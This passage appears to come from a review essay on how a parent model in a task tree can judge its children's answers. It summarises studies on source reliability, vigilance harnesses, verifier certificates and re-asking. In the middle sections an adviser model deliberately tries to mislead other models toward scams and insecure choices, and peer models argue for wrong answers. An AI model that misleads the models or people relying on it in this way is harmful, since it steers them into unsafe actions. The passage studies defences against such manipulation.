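A parent that cannot judge an answer may still be able to judge its source. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) gave models a record of how several other models had answered earlier questions. When a previously reliable peer answered incorrectly and a previously unreliable one answered correctly, the accuracy of small models trained in the usual way barely changed, so they were mostly ignoring the record and judging the current answers.

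Zhou and colleagues therefore split the task. The model first reads only the record and describes how reliable each peer has been. It then sees the new question, the peers' answers and its own description. In the hardest test, one of four peers was always right and the other three gave plausible wrong answers. GPT-5.2 scored 87.5% alone on a set of graduate-level science questions, 92.5% with the peers' answers but no record, and 97.5% with this method. The set had only 40 questions, so the gain from 92.5% to 97.5% amounts to two more correct answers.

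The method fails when a previously reliable source starts giving wrong answers. In the reversed test, Gemini 3 Flash lost more than 40 percentage points. The experiments also guaranteed one reliable peer. In a tree, such a record would help a parent choose between children, but not detect when all of them get a subquestion wrong.

### Models that can rate advice but still follow it

Models sometimes follow advice they can recognise as bad. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) had six models find a safe download among dangerous websites, choose the best offer among listings that included a scam, and pick the code change that repaired a security hole. Another model, GPT-5, knew the best choice and advised them at each step, trying either to help or to mislead them.

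Without advice, the models solved about 71% of the tasks. Good advice raised this by 19.9 percentage points, and bad advice lowered it by 40.6. Yet when Robinson and colleagues asked the models to rate the advised actions from −1 (harmful) to 1 (ideal), they rated bad advice −0.47 on average and good advice 0.54. The researchers conclude that the models could judge the advice but didn't use that judgement unprompted because they trusted the advice too readily.

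The proposed remedy, a "vigilance harness", asks the model in separate contexts which action the adviser recommends, how it rates that action without seeing the adviser's arguments, and what it would do without advice. A formula turns the ratings into a running estimate of the adviser's usefulness, and the system follows the advice only if that estimate exceeds the model's own estimated ability. This is again the rule for a single disagreement, with the two estimates in place of r and p.

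Robinson and colleagues compared the harness with a prompt warning that the advice might be helpful or manipulative. The table combines their average changes.

| Protection | Solved with bad advice | Solved with good advice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 91% | 61% |
| Warning prompt | 49% | 76% | 62% |
| Harness | 67% | 74% | 70% |
| Never showing the advice | 71% | 71% | 71% |

The harness undid most of the harm, but it also removed most of the benefit, and on average it did no better than ignoring the adviser. The settings help explain this. The estimate of usefulness starts at 0.5. One rating of 0.54 raises it only to 0.57, well below the models' typical solo accuracy, and even a perfect rating raises it only to 0.75. So if the estimate resets for each task, the harness will reject most good advice on tasks with a single decision. A less cautious formula might keep more of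 the benefit, since the ratings distinguished good advice from bad.

By these averages, the harness is worth using if more than about 32% of advice is bad, and the warning prompt if more than about 46% is. Few trees are likely to have children that give bad answers this often. The experiment also had only 24 tasks, and a child that makes honest mistakes may be harder to catch than an adviser arguing for a scam.

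### Returning evidence with the answer

A tree's designer can show a worker its children's reasoning as well as their answers, but tests of whether this helps have had mixed results. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, seeing peers' reasoning usually helped a model when all the peers were trying to answer correctly. With no track record for the peers, Qwen 3 30B scored 65% on the science questions when it saw only their answers and 82.5% when it saw their reasoning too. When three of the four peers argued for deliberately wrong answers, seeing the reasoning could lower a model's score. GPT-5 mini's fell from 87.5% to 75%, a difference of five questions out of 40.

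Evidence that a parent can check for itself should be safer to rely on than an argument. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a system that examines an AI agent's finished work and, instead of only a score, returns a certificate recording the checks it ran, where the evidence came from and what remains unresolved. On 445 runs of computer tasks, its verdicts were more accurate than those of the best competing system that used a language model as the judge. But the system also runs its own checks, so the improvement may come from the extra checking and not from the form of the report. Nobody appears to have tested such certificates as child answers in a tree.

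### Asking again in a fresh context

When a parent disagrees with a child, it can give the same subquestion to another worker that has seen neither answer. Experiments have tested parts of this idea, including a fresh reader in Gong and colleagues' study, but apparently none has tested the whole procedure in a tree.

Checking a child's answer with a second child could take little extra computation, because the parent needs to do it only when it disagrees with the first child. Suppose the parent is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and each child on 80%, with independent errors. The parent and the first child then disagree on 38% of questions. If the parent asks a second child only in those cases and goes with the majority, it is right 86.4% of the time, compared with 80% if it always defers to the first child. Asking both children every time would give the same accuracy, because a third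 opinion cannot change the majority when the first two agree.

The gain disappears if the children share their mistakes, so the second child should be a different model or use a different source. The parent should also leave its own answer out of the question, since a question like "Wasn't it Laika?" could lead the child to agree.

### Reporting disagreement and judging only the inference

Having the parent report disagreements upward is still largely a proposal. Luo and colleagues counted how often models flagged a conflict but did not measure whether a flag would help a worker above. Gong and colleagues' warnings suggest that a useful report would give a specific reason for doubt, such as "The child says Albert II, but its own source says that Albert II did not orbit." The next worker can check that claim, whereas "this answer may be wrong" gives it very little to check. A false report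 could also make other workers doubt a right answer, so the value of reporting depends on the parent's precision.

Designers could also tell a parent to assume its children's answers are true and judge only what follows from them, as Ought told its human judges. Some automated systems do the opposite. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026), for example, prompts its final worker to use its own knowledge and reasoning to correct any errors it finds. No experiment appears to have compared the two instructions in the same tree.

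A parent told to judge only the inference, and not the child answers themselves, would stop replacing correct answers with its own mistaken ones if it obeyed, but Sun and colleagues found that models struggle to set their own knowledge aside. Another worker would also have to check the facts, because a parent given the wrong answer "Albert II" would draw a valid inference from it and still pass a wrong answer up the tree.
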